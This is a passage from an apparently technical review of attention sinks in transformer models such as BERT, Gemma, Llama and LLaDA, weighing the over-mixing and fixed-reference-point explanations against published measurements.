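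Barbero and colleagues ask instead why sinks are useful. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations can become too similar to distinguish. A head that attends to a sink mixes less. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $N$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(N)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \;\le\; C^{N}\sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{N}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

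Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the total attention weight that the heads give to one step of the path, plus a term for the residual connection if the path stays at the same token. If every token gives 80% of its attention to a sink, the weights on other tokens shrink to a fifth of what they would otherwise be. A path that moves between ordinary tokens three times then counts for 1/125 as much.

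They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' representations when the start token was missing. This shows that the trained model relies on the start token to limit mixing, but it doesn't show that training produced the sink for that reason.

The argument that sinks reduce mixing applies to BERT only if the sink does not itself collect information from the text. Otherwise, a change to one word could reach every other token in two steps through the sink. A decoder's first token meets this condition because it cannot attend to later words. BERT's [SEP] can attend to the words in the text, but more than 90% of its attention goes to [SEP] tokens, which has nearly the same effect. The vertical heads of BERT-large also fit the argument, since forcing them to mix all the tokens did far more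 damage than removing them.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report that both predictions held in their tests, and they found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. But Gu and colleagues found that larger models tended to have more obvious sinks in only Pythia, one of the five families of decoders they compared. They also found sinks in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. BERT-base has only 12 layers and short inputs, yet it gives [SEP] more than half of its attention in the middle layers. Over-mixing may make sinks more useful in very large models, but it is unlikely to be the only reason they form.

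### Fixed reference points

*What are you sinking?* proposes that tokens need fixed reference points for comparing their representations. In this account, LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma have one such point, the start token. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 have several weaker ones. The encoders BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have two, one at each end of the input.

For BERT, the two points match the shift from [CLS] to [SEP] that Clark and colleagues measured, but they leave out the periods and commas that attract attention in the deep layers. The paper also contrasts a sink concentration of 32% in BERT's first layer with 80–90% in decoders. Its own tables show less of a divide:

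| Model | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% | 64% |
| Gemma-7B | 61% | 54% |

Phi-2, also a decoder, starts at 35%. The measure counts the top fifth of positions, whichever tokens those are, so a head that attends to neighbouring words can score highly without having a sink. Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mainly to recent tokens.

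The paper attributes the number of reference points mainly to position encoding. It argues that rotary encoding favours the first token because that token's rotation is zero. But rotary scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, so numbering the positions from 100 instead of 0 would leave them unchanged. Both of its encoders also add position vectors to the input and attend in both directions, so they cannot show which of the two features matters. GPT-2 and LLaDA supply the missing combinations:

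| Position encoding | Attention to earlier tokens only | Attention in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Position vectors added to the input | GPT-2: first token | BERT: special tokens and punctuation |
| Rotary | Llama: first token | LLaDA: mainly whitespace and mask tokens |

In these four models, the direction of attention predicts the kind of sink better than the position encoding does.
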